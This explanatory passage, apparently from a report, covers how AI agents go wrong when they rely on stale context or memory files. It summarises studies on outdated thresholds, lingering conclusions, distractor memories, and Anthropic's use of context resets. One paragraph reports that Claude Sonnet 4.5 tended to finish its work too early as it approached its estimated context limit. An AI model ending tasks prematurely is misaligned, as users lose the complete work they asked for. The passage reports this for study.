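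An agent can rely on outdated information that it never saved to a memory file. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent read in a file that orders of at least 100 qualified for free shipping. The researchers then lowered the threshold in the file to 50 without telling the agent. When they asked about an order of 60, the agent relied on the old text in its context and answered that the order didn't qualify. It could have avoided the error by rereading the file.

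### Correcting a fact but not its consequences

If this agent had also saved the conclusion "an order of 60 doesn't qualify", correcting the threshold in its notes would leave that conclusion in place. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the effect of such outdated conclusions on 462 questions. After the researchers corrected the original fact, agents answered 90.7% correctly with the old conclusion still in memory and 99.6% after its removal. Replacing the old conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from what the conclusion stated, not from the extra text.

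A model may also recognize a memory is out of date and still fail to act on the new information. *STALE* (2026) found this in a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later event implicitly made an earlier memory wrong. Models were especially likely to go wrong when the question was worded as if the old information were still true. Similarly, many people who knew someone had tampered with their word lists still accepted an added word.

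When the notes are the only source, the agent has nothing to check them against. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) created this situation by moving important requirements out of the user's instructions and into the agent's memory. Adding irrelevant entries to the memory lowered the agent's scores, and adding wrong or contradictory ones lowered them further. The test covered only four tasks and one model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Because the agent had to rely on its memory, the lower scores aren't evidence that it was careless.

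### When developers can do without resets

Developers can change how much an agent has to rely on written notes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Summarizing the conversation didn't solve this, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the context and started a new agent with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Any information the new agent needed from the earlier session had to be in that file or in the project itself.

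Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency. When an Anthropic engineer built a later system with it, he dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session, with automatic summaries to keep the context short. He also changed other parts of the system, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Opus 4.5 still depended on written text to retain earlier facts, since the summaries replaced much of the earlier conversation.
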